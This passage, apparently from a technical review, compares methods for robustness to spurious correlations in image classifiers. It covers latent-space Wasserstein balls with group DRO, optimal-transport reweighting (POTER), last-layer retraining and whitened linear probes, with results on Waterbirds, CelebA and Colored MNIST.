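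In the last three rows, the minority group looks different at test time than in training. Jo and colleagues rotated the minority digits by 90 degrees. On Waterbirds, they trained on waterfowl such as mallards and tested on seabirds such as gulls. On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses at test. The ball added 2.0 to 12.3 points in these rows. Jo and colleagues ran both methods themselves here, but the 5.9-point gain on the rotated digits is uncertain because group DRO's results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 8.2 points).

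They also varied $\varepsilon$ on the shifted versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with the learning rate and weight penalty fixed. Worst-group accuracy was clearly higher with a ball than at $\varepsilon=0$, which is good evidence that the ball itself helps. But it helps with the shifts involving glasses and unfamiliar species, whereas group DRO had already removed most of the reliance on the known shortcuts, gender and background.

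Both methods scored higher on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original because the original labels three landbird species as waterbirds. With the labels corrected and no shift, group DRO reached 94.1% and the version with the latent-space ball reached 95.1%.

Jo and colleagues also tested the latent cost without group information, training with a single Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset. They used the shifted Waterbirds and CelebA and the same training settings as for the combined method. At every radius they tried, worst-group accuracy was far below the combined method's 93.7% and 72.1%. They attribute this to the single ball, which does not allow for large changes in group proportions and has one radius for groups of very different sizes. The shared settings may also have suited the combined method better.

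In principle, a single ball could supply more waterbirds on land by moving the features of waterbirds on water. Its radius would have to be large enough to change the background in feature space, but an isotropic ball of that size also allows equally long moves towards the features of landbirds. Jo and colleagues did not measure how far changing the background moves the features, so it is unclear whether any of their balls was large enough to include such a change.

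The tuning also used group labels. On the original datasets, the settings and stopping time were chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For the shifted datasets, each group's training images were arranged along a line according to their features, the fifth at either end was held out, and $\varepsilon$ was chosen to maximise accuracy on the minority group. *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* has a similar two-level design but learns the sizes of the ambiguity sets.

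### Reweighting images instead of moving them

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent transport cost without a ball or an adversary. Its method, POTER, calculates the transport cost from the training set to a reference set, then uses the result to set each training image's weight, without changing the images or their features.

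For Waterbirds, the reference set is the 599 validation images with mismatched backgrounds. The cost is the squared Euclidean distance between features from a fixed encoder trained on ImageNet, and labels cannot change. Solving the transport problem gives each training image a number $f_i$, which measures how quickly the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's new weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. POTER then balances the two classes, caps the largest weights, and trains a network once in the ordinary way, drawing images according to the resulting weights.

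On Waterbirds, this raises the share of weight on images with a mismatched background from 5% to about 22% among waterbirds (shown on land) and from 5% to about 52% among landbirds (shown on water). The method needs some mismatched images in the training data, though it may not need many. On a version of Colored MNIST without label noise, worst-group accuracy was 98.4% when 20% of the training images had the mismatched colour and 95.1% when only 1% did.

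POTER's worst-group accuracy was 72.5% on the standard Colored MNIST, 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. These results were close to group DRO's on all three datasets, although POTER did not use group labels for the training images. Its advantage was much larger when some of the training labels were wrong.

| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
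| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

*Worst-group accuracy in per cent when a given share of training labels is flipped at random. KNN-RAD corrects labels using neighbouring examples, then retrains the last layer.*

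Methods that emphasise high-loss examples also emphasise mislabelled ones. By contrast, POTER gives little weight to a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, because its features are far from those of real waterbirds on land. When 60% of the labels in the minority groups were wrong, POTER reached 78.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 7.5% for KNN-RAD.

These results do not show that the same cost would work well in a ball. POTER needs a change of background to have a noticeable cost, because otherwise waterbirds on water would match the reference set as well as waterbirds on land do, whereas a ball needs that change to have a low cost. In one test, the researchers changed only the encoder used to compute the weights. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9% with the ImageNet encoder, 91.0% with a network trained by ERM on Waterbirds itself, and 87.9% with SigLIP 2. The ERM result shows that an encoder that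 has learned the shortcut does not hurt POTER, but in a ball such an encoder could give changes to the shortcut a high cost.

Another test kept the features but replaced the transport calculation with each training image's distance to its nearest reference images, and accuracy fell to 76.7%. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, but the transport calculation makes them share a limited amount of weight.

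The standard version uses group labels on the validation data both to build the reference set and to choose its settings. A version that used group labels for neither purpose reached 89.3% on Waterbirds. But in the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears about equally often on both backgrounds, so the set contains evidence that the background does not determine the label, even without group labels.

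### Ordinary features often contain the core feature

A latent transport cost can heavily penalize changes to the bird only if the latent space represents the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary networks usually represent it, even when their predictions depend heavily on the background.

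Networks were first trained on Waterbirds with ERM, then tested on both ordinary test images and images of birds against plain grey. When the training backgrounds matched the bird 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. When the training backgrounds always matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably supplied some of the features they used to recognise birds.

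Deep feature reweighting discards the final layer of an ERM network and fits a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. All the earlier layers stay fixed.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Kirichenko and colleagues. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.*

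The balanced data came from the validation set, so the method uses group labels for training as well as tuning. On both datasets, retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

A network's learned representation does not always contain the core feature in usable form. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images that showed a simple digit, 0 or 1, as the shortcut above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new final layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer did much worse. If the core feature was easier, such as a second digit, a new layer could recover it even when the shortcut always matched the label.

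On a coloured version of MNIST, they could recover the digits from networks whose original worst-group accuracy was zero. The weighted cost's modest 0.57 on Colored MNIST may therefore have an explanation other than missing shape information, although that result came from different networks.

Earlier studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on four datasets and found no improvement over ERM when the two sets had the same group balance. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. They also found that two methods that need no group labels for retraining work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the ERM network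 misclassifies.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### What an isotropic distance does with those features

A latent space can contain both the core feature and the shortcut while its Euclidean distance treats them equally. In the two-feature regression example, suppose a network's features are exactly the core feature $S$ and the shortcut $V$. Refitting the final layer on balanced data, where the shortcut is reversed half the time, gives the core-only model, whose error stays at 0.50 if the shortcut later reverses. Robust training with an isotropic ball around the original training data uses the same features, but the error after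 the reversal is at least 1 at every radius. The results differ because only the balanced data provide information about which feature is reliable.

One could also use balanced data to set a weighted cost, for example by finding the directions in feature space that separate backgrounds but not birds. But anyone with such data can simply retrain the final layer, so the ball would have to offer something more, such as protection against new species or glasses.

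Changing the geometry of the latent space can help even without group labels. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, froze its features and fitted a logistic regression to them with a squared Euclidean penalty. They compared raw features with whitened ones, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

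The comparison amounts to changing the transport cost, although they do not discuss Wasserstein balls. For logistic regression, a Euclidean ball adds $\rho\|\theta\|$ to the ordinary loss. A model that minimises the ordinary loss plus $\tau\|\theta\|^2$ also minimises this robust loss at $\rho=2\tau\|\theta\|$, because the two penalties then have the same gradient at that model. Whitening lowers the adversary's transport cost for moving along high-variance directions.

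On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It was 23.6 points better than standardising each feature, so standardising did about 10 points worse than leaving the features alone. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut.

In the regression example, whitening kept the shortcut's coefficient at four times the core feature's, while a Euclidean cost lowered the ratio towards 1. The result here differs because the shortcut has a different scale. If the latent space stretches $V$ by a factor of five, a Euclidean cost in that space puts a weight of 25 on the original $V$. In the original units, the ratio then rises from 4 towards 25 as the penalty grows, while whitening still keeps it at 4. Whitening removes the advantage a shortcut gets from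 its large variance, but not the advantage it gets from predicting better.

In the simulation of Holstege and colleagues, the shortcut has five times the scale of the core feature but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, while the core feature predicts nearly every label. By their theorem, the whitened classifier has a weight of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.02 on the shortcut, once both have the same scale. Waterbirds probably resembles this case. Whitening should not be enough on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that high-variance features are spurious.

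### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a pixel-space ball with a latent-space ball on Waterbirds, CelebA or Colored MNIST using the same network, data and tuning. Jo and colleagues say a latent cost is more effective than one on raw data, but all their experiments with a ball use the latent cost. The earlier comparison of pixel and feature distance used digits without a shortcut. The comparison of weighted and isotropic costs on Colored MNIST computed both costs on the same learned features.

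The whitening experiment comes closest to changing only the cost, but it uses a single linear layer and compares two distances in the same latent space. A comparison with pixel space would also require a separate radius for each cost, because the units differ.

The choice of that radius could affect the answer as much as the cost does. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature use group-labelled data for tuning, even when they train without it. Such data can reveal which radius makes a model rely less on the background, but a developer who does not know the shortcut would not have it. Holstege and colleagues balanced the classes, not the groups, when they chose the strength of their penalty, so their gain on Waterbirds is better evidence of what changing the cost can do for that developer.
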